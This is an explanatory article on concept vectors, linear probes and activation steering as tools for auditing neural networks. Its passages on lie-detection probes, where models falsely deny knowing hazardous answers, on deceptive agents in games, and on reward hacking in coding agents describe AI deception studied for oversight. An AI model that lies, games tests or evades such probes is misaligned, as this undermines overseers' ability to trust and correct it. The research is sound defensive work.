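# Testing and steering neural networks along human-named concepts, for oversight and audit

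## What a concept axis is

A concept axis is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to a human-named concept, such as "striped", "female" or "being tested", and is identified using labelled examples. One can use it to measure how strongly the concept is present while the network processes an input, test whether a decision depends on the concept, or push the activity along the axis and observe what changes. Auditors want to do this because they can learn only so much from a model's outputs. With black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, an auditor can compare a hiring model's verdicts on matched applicants but cannot check whether its internal activity tracks an applicant's sex. That requires white-box access, which includes the network's weights and internal activity.

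### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a restaurant review, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer, roughly speaking, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called the activation at that layer. A language model produces one such list at each layer for every word or piece of a word. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, and each list has 768 entries.

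Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where distance and direction work much as they do on the map. To look for an axis for "praise" in such a space, one can run a few hundred restaurant reviews, half of them praise and half complaints, through the network and record the activations at one layer. If the praise lies mostly to one side of the complaints, an arrow from the middle of the complaints to the middle of the praise is a candidate axis. This is the simplest of several ways to compute the arrow. The concept vector is the list of numbers that gives the arrow its direction. The complaints are the contrast set, and they do as much to define the concept as the praise does. If they were replaced with weather reports, the arrow would have more to do with food than with approval.

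A single neuron, meaning one entry in the list, is a poor measure of a concept because a neuron in a language model tends to respond to many concepts at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. Concepts may line up with directions instead because the next layer can easily use information that lies along a direction. A measurement along a direction is a weighted sum of the entries, and weighted sums are most of what the next layer computes. This explanation is still largely speculative, according to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

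There is evidence that networks do arrange information this way. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained separate classifiers at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Each classifier could use only weighted sums of the activations at its depth. After the first of the network's 16 main blocks, the classifier got 94% of held-out images wrong, and the error fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. The layers only rearrange information already in the picture into a form that such a classifier can use more easily. The training objective applies directly only to the final layer, so the order in the earlier layers is a by-product.

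### Reading along an axis and pushing along it

The projection of an activation is how far it lies along the axis. Suppose a layer had only two entries, the concept vector for praise were (0.8, 0.6), and a review produced the activation (3, 1). The projection would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Another review, with activation (1, −2), would have a projection of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.4, so by this measure it is less approving.

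A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a labelled concept. A linear probe projects the activations onto a direction and applies a cut-off. Alain and Bengio, who first called these classifiers probes, compare them to thermometers placed at many points in the network, because they measure the network without changing it.

The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three reviews full of praise project to 5, 4 and 2, and three complaints project to 3, 1 and 0. The praising review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks examples. When the concept is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms,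 because even a small fraction of the negatives can outnumber the positives.

Steering means changing the activation along the axis while the network runs. Adding twice the concept vector to (3, 1) gives (4.6, 2.2), whose projection is 5, and the later layers then use the altered activation. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, steered GPT-2 this way on real reviews. They first found, for each sentence, a vector that made the model reproduce it. They then shifted that vector by a multiple of the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews. Adding half or all of the difference left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while adding one and a half times the difference produced "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, subtracting one and a half times the difference turned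 "the taste is excellent!" into repetitive text about bitterness, and it took twice the difference to produce a clean "the taste is unpleasant". Anyone who steers therefore has to search for a strength that changes the output without damaging the prose.

A very small push instead measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes for a small step along the axis. It can do this even when the final answer stays the same.

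### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

The idea of a concept axis is older than today's language models. A word embedding assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that "King – Man + Woman" lands very close to "Queen", as if the step from male to female had the same direction and length for every word. The result became famous, but the regularity was patchy, and whether a relation appeared as a direction depended on the relation. The paper's vectors yielded correct answers to almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues recount that a later embedding, GloVe, reached 75% on one analogy test and fell below 30% on a larger one.

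Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used differences between word vectors to find bias. They took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. The differences were not parallel, partly because some words have meanings their partners lack. "Grandfather" is also a verb in regulation, for example, while "grandmother" is not. Pooling several pairs reduces the effect of these extra meanings. When they projected occupations onto the simpler she–he axis, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were near the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" near the "he" end. The positions had a moderate correlation, 0.51, with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was.

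In the same work, "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. Zero on a concept axis is therefore not necessarily the neutral point, and a projection is meaningful only in comparison with other projections.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the method from word lists to the inner layers of any trained network. The user collects examples of a concept, in some experiments as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for those examples from its activations for random pictures. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The network need not have been built to recognise the concept. However, a CAV can reflect incidental features of its examples. When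 Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

Researchers had already changed faces in generated images by shifting activations along a "smile" direction when Subramani and colleagues applied steering vectors to language models in 2022. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) simplified the method so that it needed only one pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracted one activation from the other and added the scaled difference to later runs. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of a larger GPT-2 raised the share of completions containing wedding words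 from about 2% to more than 90%.

### The linear representation hypothesis

By 2023, people were finding directions by subtracting word pairs, fitting probes and adding vectors, and often treated the results as the same thing. The common assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked what the hypothesis means and when the three practices agree.

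Their argument starts from the last step of a language model. There the model has one vector, λ, for the text so far, and a vector γ for every possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ), where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. It follows that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man" and all similar pairs, the component of λ along that shared direction gives the log-odds between the two words in each pair, up to a positive scale factor that depends on the pair. The direction can therefore be used as a probe for the concept. Steering requires adding a vector to λ that raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing unrelated choices, such as "King" over "king". This vector is generally different from the probe, and Park and colleagues derive a way to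 convert one into the other.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether concepts correspond to directions inside Meta's language model LLaMA-2. It covers 27 concepts, ranging from verb tense to French versus Spanish. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, matched word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. Shifting the model's representation of "Long live the" along the male-to-female direction made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word, and with larger shifts "king" dropped out of the top five.

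The theory assumes that each concept has two values, that word pairs exist which differ only in that concept, and that a single output word reveals which value holds. The proofs cover only the final layer. They also depend on how angles are measured, which training does not determine. One can stretch and skew the space of word vectors, undo the change in λ, and get exactly the same outputs with different angles between concepts. Park and colleagues pick a measure under which concepts that can vary freely of each other are at right angles, but say they have no principle for choosing among such measures. An auditor should therefore be wary when perpendicular vectors are offered as evidence that two concepts are unrelated. Lee, Canby and colleagues add that random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*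 (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) later extended the account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a proof of why linear structure should arise from training. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can hold exponentially more linear features than it has neurons, even if each must remain readable by a weighted sum.

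The theory's restriction to the final layer is more of a problem, because probing and steering usually work best in the middle of a network. Subramani and colleagues could make GPT-2 reproduce a target sentence perfectly by adding a vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12. When they added the vector just before the output, the generated text scored under 7 out of 100 for overlap with the target. Nobody has yet explained why the directions are clearest in the middle layers, which the theory does not cover.

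The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Hardly any experiment could refute the weak form, that some features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues propose replacing the general question with claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. An experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" were right only 62–75% of the time, although the network did represent the pieces linearly, as "my piece" or "your piece". Probes for that distinction were right 99% of the time.

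The same survey recommends a second distinction, between whether a concept can be read from an activation and whether the network uses it. A good probe shows only that the concept can be read, so showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Named and discovered directions

Every axis so far began with a name. An algorithm can also find directions without labels, which are then named afterwards. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction. A language model then compares texts where a feature is strong with texts where it is weak, and proposes a name. Peng and colleagues collect examples of these names, including "Byzantine Empire", "tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy"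 and "a person named Katie or Kathryn".

A set of named axes can omit a concept that the model uses. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives an extreme example in which changing any one of several yes-or-no features flips the model's answer. An analyst who has every feature but one can predict the answer no better than chance. The paper proposes a completeness score, which measures how much of the model's accuracy one can recover from the named concepts alone. In this example, the score falls from 1 to 0 when a single concept is missing. The example is contrived, but a low score on a real system is a useful warning that the list of concepts is incomplete.

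Discovered directions fail in other ways. The rebuilt activation carries less information than the original, and the concept an auditor cares about may not have its own distinct feature. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 detection tasks in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. In another evaluation, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, and prompting steered the model better. The names given to discovered directions are also guesses. For models that learn their own concepts during training, a related case, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists spurious concepts and ambiguous interpretation among the main weaknesses.

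Peng and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are best for discovering unknown concepts, and that other tools are usually better for acting on known ones. One study they describe used autoencoder features to find what predicted human ratings of chatbot answers. The study found that raters preferred toxic answers and disliked answers that stressed environmental sustainability. An auditor probably wouldn't have listed either concept beforehand. Once such a concept has a name, an auditor can label examples of it and check for it directly, so a discovered direction can be the first step towards a named axis.

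### Which method answers which question

Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, survey methods for explaining concepts in networks, from single neurons to whole layers, and warn that a probe may pick up a correlation that the network does not use. An auditor therefore has to decide which question to answer before choosing a tool. The method in the last row of the table changes the network itself, so it concerns designers more than auditors of finished systems.

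| Auditor's question | Kind of method | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept present? | Projection onto a concept axis, or a probe | A score for each input, and an AUROC over a labelled set |
| Does the decision depend on it? | Sensitivity along the axis | How much the output changes for a small step towards the concept |
| What happens if someone changes it? | Steering | Outputs with and without the push, at several strengths |
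| Can designers build it in? | A concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which the network must pass its information before it answers | Concept values that people can read |

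## Defining a concept and computing its axis

Reading a concept, testing a decision's sensitivity to it and steering along it all start from a concept vector. Producing one takes six steps: writing down what the concept means, choosing a contrast set, collecting examples, recording the activations, choosing a layer and computing the vector. The computation takes a few lines of code. The earlier steps determine what the axis measures, and mistakes in them are easy to miss because the computation still returns a vector.

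### The definition and the contrast set

An auditor who wants an axis for honesty could contrast honest, correct statements with either lies or honest mistakes. Suppose each statement has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the statement matches the facts and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if it matches what the speaker believes and 0 if not. An honest, correct statement is then (1, 1), a typical lie is (0, 0) and an honest mistake is (0, 1). Subtracting the lie from the honest, correct statement gives the axis (1, 1), while subtracting the mistake gives (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. The axis built from mistakes measures accuracy and cannot distinguish lies from honest mistakes, because both have the same projection onto it.

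A written definition helps to prevent this. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that goes against the model's own belief, and defines that belief as whatever the model asserts consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. This excludes hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood without believing otherwise. Most earlier work conflated the two, according to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025).

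Al Zami and colleagues tested two axes on such lies. For the persona axis, they had language models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The hardest test used replies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier checks had shown that it knew. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every such denial reached an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. To remove this cue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 true statements. Their three main persona axes then did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, and only reached the edge of the random range on Gemma. On Mistral, one of the three did clearly better than random directions.

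The knowledge axis isolates whether the model has the correct answer, which is the difference between a lie and an honest error. Al Zami and colleagues contrasted 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, about private, unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question, so the wording of the reply could not affect the axis. The axis separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The questions still differed, and a text classifier could sort them into the two groups with 95% accuracy. A more closely matched set of questions lowered that to 86%, and an axis built from this set met all 11 criteria fixed in advance.

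*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) separates intent from accident in another way. In 25 of the 1,261 rounds where deceptive agents pledged to cooperate, the agent intended to cooperate but a random error in the game reversed its move. A classifier trained on activations distinguished planned lies from these accidents with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for a classifier that used the fields of the prompt and 0.65 for one that used the agent's message. This suggests that intent can be detected separately from outcome, though 25 accidents is a small sample.

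Even near-synonyms give different axes. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for deception and dishonesty have a cosine of 0.76, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Honesty and dishonesty have a cosine of about −0.52, whereas exact opposites would have −1. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found, across 16 language models, that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not opposites. An auditor may also need to split a concept such as deception into narrower ones, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) does by probing fabrication and omission separately.

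For a concept with no natural opposite, such as "striped", the usual contrast is a set of random examples. The axis then captures everything that distinguishes the concept examples from the random ones. Kim and colleagues narrow the axis by using related concepts as the contrast instead. Comparing stripes with a pool of dotted and meshed textures gives an axis for stripes rather than for texture in general.

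Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that when a concept has an opposite, researchers should name it and treat the pair as the unit. In their example, if calm is contrasted with a mixture of many other emotions, most of them negative, the axis largely measures pleasant against unpleasant, and its meaning shifts whenever someone changes the mixture. Naming anxiety as the opposite keeps the meaning fixed.

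When matched counterexamples are unavailable, a common fallback is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the concept examples, from the concept examples' average, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. The resulting vector has the same direction as if only the average of the examples without the concept were subtracted, but it is (1 − p) times as long, where p is the share of the data that has the concept.

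### Examples and activations

The examples should cover the forms in which the concept will appear. For gender, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) combines texts that mark it explicitly, for instance with pronouns, and texts that only imply it through stereotyped traits or occupations. It then tests the model on separate inputs, which is sensible because an axis can fit peculiarities of the examples used to compute it.

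The two sides should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. One way to do this is to have a language model write both. For the pair "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", Scherbakov and colleagues supply a short description in which one agent works towards the intended objective, while another exploits the reward system for credit without achieving that objective. The language model invents a situation and writes one story for each side, with the same cast and a similar course of events. A drawback of generated text is that probes perform worse when trained on text that the model under study did not write, as Al Zami and colleagues note from earlier research.

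Next, the analyst runs the examples through the network and records activations. In an image network, a layer's output is a grid of numbers with several channels, which the analyst must flatten into one long list. A language model produces an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst must choose which to use. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, use the activation at the final token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Al Zami and colleagues average over the tokens of the reply. Scherbakov and colleagues average over the story but drop its first 50 tokens, presumably because the opening does not show which side the story is on.

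The text around the example has a smaller effect. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, including bare text, a user's message and an assistant's reply. Across three models, the average cosine between vectors from different formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98. Vectors for concepts that describe how an answer is presented, such as verbosity, changed direction most, while those for moral and emotional concepts hardly changed. An auditor interested in verbosity should therefore extract the vector in the same format the model will run in.

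### Choosing the layer

As a rough guide for image networks, simple concepts such as colours and edges appear in early layers and more abstract ones nearer the output (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *Navigating Neural Space*). In practice, people compute a vector at every layer and compare the results on held-out examples.

To choose a layer, Cyberey and colleagues gave language models a sentence about a person and asked for the person's gender. For each prompt they calculated a disparity score, the probability of a female word as the next token minus the probability of a male word. They penalised each layer by the square of this score on prompts whose projection had the opposite sign to the score. They then selected the layer with the lowest penalty, excluding the last 5% of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 25 of 32. Scherbakov and colleagues selected the layer that best sorted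 held-out stories, which was layer 14 of the same model. The gender prompts require the model to give the concept as the next word, which probably favours late layers.

The choice of layer can greatly affect how well a probe works. On the denials of knowledge described above, a standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20, far worse than guessing. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but still flagged none of them at the benchmark's strict cut-off.

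The best layer for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues read concepts most clearly at layer 23 of 36, but steering at layer 19 expressed them most strongly. They also offer a partial explanation of why steering works in middle layers. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In blocks 9 to 18 of Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward parts push against the concept vector's direction at the end of the network, and from block 19 they push along it. This switch occurs within one block of the best steering layer in all three models they tested. A calculation based on these contributions predicted the best steering layer to within one layer, so an analyst may be able to skip much of the search.

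### Three ways to compute the vector

The original CAV comes from a linear classifier. Write a for an activation and t for its label, +1 with the concept and −1 without. One version, ridge regression, finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σ (t − w · a − b)² + λ|w|²,

where the sum runs over the examples and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The CAV is w divided by its length, also called the classifier's normal. A support vector machine is the more usual choice. It looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sides.

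The difference of means needs no training. With μ₊ as the average activation of the concept examples and μ₋ as that of the contrast set, the vector is

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

The weighted mean difference, which Cyberey and colleagues introduced, replaces human labels with the model's own output. Let s be the disparity score of a prompt, h its activation and h₀ the average activation of neutral prompts, whose scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05. For the female side,

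u_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s,

where both sums run over prompts with scores above 0.05. The male side u_M has the same formula over prompts with scores below −0.05. After scaling both to length 1, the vector is u_F − u_M. Strongly gendered prompts thus count for more than faintly gendered ones, and the neutral prompts fix the starting point.

Cyberey and colleagues checked how well the projections tracked the disparity scores on eight language models. The weighted version had a higher correlation than the plain difference of means on six models and the same correlation on two. The gap was largest on Qwen-7B (0.88 against 0.69), where the plain difference placed some prompts that the model treated as male on the female side. The weighted vector also removed gender bias better on six of the eight models, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. The weighted method suits concepts that come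 in degrees and that the model can name in its next word. Because the weights come from the model's predictions, the axis captures what the model treats as female, which may not match a human label.

All single-vector methods assume that a flat boundary can separate the examples and that the concept is uniform enough for one direction to capture most of it (Walker, 2024). In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker pairs examples from opposite sides of the boundary and finds a vector that aligns with the steps between them. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a small step along this vector almost always raised the target digit's score more than a step along the CAV did. Searching for boundary pairs makes this vector slower to compute than the CAV.

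### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

The classifier normal and the difference of means can point in quite different directions even with unlimited data. Take a layer with two entries. Examples without praise have the average activation (0, 0) and examples with praise have (2, 0), so praise affects only the first entry. On both sides, the activations scatter around their average with covariance

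Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Each entry varies by about 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together. The second entry might reflect how formal the text is.

The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). For the classifier, take the linear discriminant, which has the formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) and gives the best linear separation when the scatter is bell-shaped and equal on both sides. Here

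Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]],

so w is proportional to (1, −0.8). This is about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. The negative weight is useful for classification. If the second entry is high, noise has probably raised the first entry too, so the classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second entry to cancel it.

This improves reading considerably. The two averages are 2 units apart in both projections. Along (1, 0), the scatter has a standard deviation of 1. With weights (1, −0.8), the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation falls to 0.6. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

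The classifier's direction is a poor choice for steering. Adding (2, 0) to an average example without praise moves it to the average of the examples with praise. Adding twice the classifier's direction, 2 × (1, −0.8) = (2, −1.6), changes the first entry by the same amount but also lowers the second by 1.6. Because the entries normally rise and fall together, the result is about 2.7 standard deviations from the centre of the praise examples, where the network has had little training. The text may become less formal as well as more approving, and an observer could wrongly attribute both changes to praise.

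Sensitivity tests have the same problem. Suppose the output depends only on the second entry, which praise does not affect. A step of length 1 along the classifier's direction still changes that entry by −0.62, so the test would wrongly show that praise lowers the output. The difference of means correctly gives zero. It is therefore usually better for steering and measuring sensitivity, while a classifier is better for deciding whether a concept is present.

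### Pattern-based CAVs and FastCAV

Pahde and colleagues built their correction to the CAV on this distinction. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the label from the activations. Their pattern-based CAV reverses the regression and predicts each entry of the activation from the label:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

With labels 0 and 1 and a share p of concept examples, the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio is the difference of means. The reversed regression also shows how to extend the method to labels with more than two values. Another advantage is that the pattern-based CAV scales with the activations. If one entry of the activations becomes ten times larger, so does the matching entry of the CAV, whereas an unpenalised logistic classifier gives that entry a tenth of its former weight.

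To test the method against a known answer, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They took the true direction from the change in activation when the timestamp was added to an image. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, an image network, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated the images better. They then used the vectors to retrain networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, and to 54% at best with a classifier. In ResNet-18, it fell only from 30% to 28%, so a more accurate direction does not guarantee a successful repair.

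The proof that the pattern-based CAV ignores noise holds only if the noise is unrelated to the label. If most of the praise in an example set is also informal, the difference of means includes the full average difference in informality between the two groups. Matching the examples for formality can prevent this error, which changing the formula would not correct.

FastCAV addresses cost. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 100,352 entries, the corresponding layer of some newer networks has more than a million, and many analyses compute hundreds of CAVs to check that results are stable. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replace the support vector machine with the average of the concept examples minus the average of all examples:

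v = μ₊ − μ_all, scaled to length 1.

This is exactly the direction of the difference of means, by the same algebra as for the whole-dataset contrast above. Computing it was on average 46 times faster than using the support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times faster.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV's vector matches the linear discriminant when both sets are bell-shaped and the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. The two-entry example doesn't meet this condition, and FastCAV would give (1, 0) for it. The full discriminant is hard to use in very large layers, because 120 images are far too few to estimate how 100,352 entries vary together. FastCAV was faster and more accurate than the full discriminant on several networks.

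### A thousand axes from generated stories

Until recently, the need for matched examples limited most projects to a few concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues used generated stories to compute axes for 1,036 concept pairs relevant to AI safety, from honesty and deception to correct and faulty code. For each pair, two language models wrote stories across five languages, ten genres and ten situations, giving 1,000 stories per side and 2,072,000 in all. Generation cost roughly $500, or $0.48 a pair. The team then computed differences of means at every layer of six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

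In the study, axes computed from only eight stories per side had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on held-out stories, depending on the model. But two axes computed from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

| Stories per side | Median AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
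| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A vector can point well away from the true direction and still sort stories, because sampling noise spreads over thousands of dimensions and mostly cancels in the projection. If two vectors share a true direction and have equal, independent noise, a cosine of 0.43 between them means each has a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction. More than half of the squared length of a steering push would then be noise. Eight examples per side may be enough for a pilot, but steering, or comparing the angles between concepts, needs at least a hundred or so.

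Some concepts need more data. Pairs whose two sides use similar words converged most slowly, and "truthfulness against lying" was among the slowest 5% in every model. This is inconvenient for auditors because that axis is one of the most useful to them.

The axes carried over well to new kinds of story. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model and tested on it, the median AUROC stayed at 0.993 or above. The directions were less stable, with a median cosine of about 0.87 between vectors from the two story-writing models' stories.

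They also checked whether the axes captured only vocabulary, because words alone could sort the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 words that best distinguished each side with neutral nouns and recomputed the vectors. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the one for "utilitarian push" had a cosine of 0.78.

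The test on real text used 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages from the web. For each side of each pair, Scherbakov and colleagues took the 128 texts with the strongest readings and marked the words where the readings peaked. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether at least one marked phrase clearly expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and between 920 and 953 of the 1,036 pairs had at least 64. Of the selected texts, 49–54% passed. Texts with the strongest readings therefore often express the concept, but the test does not measure how many other texts express it and have weaker readings.

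Steering added the concept vector at every token of the reply, scaled to 10%, 25% or 50% of the typical activation length at that layer. Each of the 1,035 pairs was tested on 24 neutral prompts. When steered towards overclaiming, for example, Qwen wrote that its "vast knowledge and exceptional intellect are second to none". The same judge, which had also drafted the prompts, gave each reply separate marks from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma.

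Strong pushes also damaged the text. At the 50% strength, pushing Qwen towards the named concept made 17% of its replies repetitive, and pushing it towards the opposite made 47% repetitive. For Gemma, the figures were 0.6% and 1.9%. A strength that works for one model or direction can therefore damage the text for another.

Scherbakov and colleagues then tracked readings along the axes while three models worked as coding agents. Each model attempted two impossible tasks, 32 times each. One task included a test with an unattainable time limit, and the other had tests that contradicted the specification. In Qwen, readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose when the agent ran the tests and fell when it rewrote the code. Readings for fear rose during the episode in all three models. These results are only descriptive, because the team chose the layers and token positions that showed the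 clearest contrast. There was also no solvable task for comparison, so fear readings might rise just as much during a long stretch of ordinary work.

Another study compared 571 correct and 127 incorrect chains of reasoning from Qwen. Uncertainty readings dropped sharply near the end of the correct chains and stayed high in the incorrect ones. But 63 of the incorrect chains never reached a final answer, which may explain part of the difference.

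The main limit that Scherbakov and colleagues state is that a high reading is evidence for a concept but not proof of it, because a nearby or correlated direction can produce the same reading. In Qwen, for example, their vectors for "warmth against coldness" and "empathy against indifference" have a cosine of 0.943. Six shared directions account for about two-thirds of the squared length of a typical vector, and the largest runs roughly from good to bad. The other limit is cost, since writing stories for a dictionary of millions of concepts would be expensive even at $0.48 a pair.

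## Checking that an axis measures the concept it is named after

Any two sets of examples yield a concept vector, even two random halves of the same set, so the claim that a vector measures the concept it is named after still needs testing. The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Score held-out examples from another source | The axis tracks a quirk of the example set |
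| Repeat with random labels or random directions | The probe memorises, or any direction would score as well |
| Repeat on an untrained network | The score comes from the input, not from anything the network learned |
| Rebuild the axis from different data | Quite different directions fit equally well |
| Compare with axes for related concepts | The axis mixes in a neighbouring concept |
| Push along the axis and observe the output | The network holds the information but does not use it |

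### Held-out examples

An axis almost always separates the examples used to build it. Suppose someone takes 16 activations, each with 4,096 entries of independent noise, labels eight of them "honest" at random, and subtracts the average of the other eight from the average of the "honest" ones. The two groups lie about 32 standard deviations apart along the resulting vector, because each activation contributed to its own group's average. The same vector separates fresh noise no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

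Examples from one collection can also share its quirks, so the held-out set should come from a different source. Scherbakov and colleagues tested their story axes on real chats and web pages. They found the most confirmed examples for broad style contrasts, such as formal versus casual, and the fewest for specialised ones, such as safe memory access versus memory errors. Memory errors are also rare in ordinary writing, which may partly explain the low count.

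An axis that fails the held-out test can still produce plausible results, so an analyst who skips the test could miss the failure. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained an image network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for clinical signs such as irregular streaks. With random images as the contrast set, the CAVs classified only 50–65% of held-out images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Yet many of the sensitivity scores computed from these CAVs agreed across layers, and they suggested that irregular signs push the network towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

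### Random labels and random directions

A flexible probe can score well by memorising which inputs carry which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this, using probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They gave every distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on those labels too. The network has had no chance to learn such labels, so a high score on them points to memorising. They defined selectivity as

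accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

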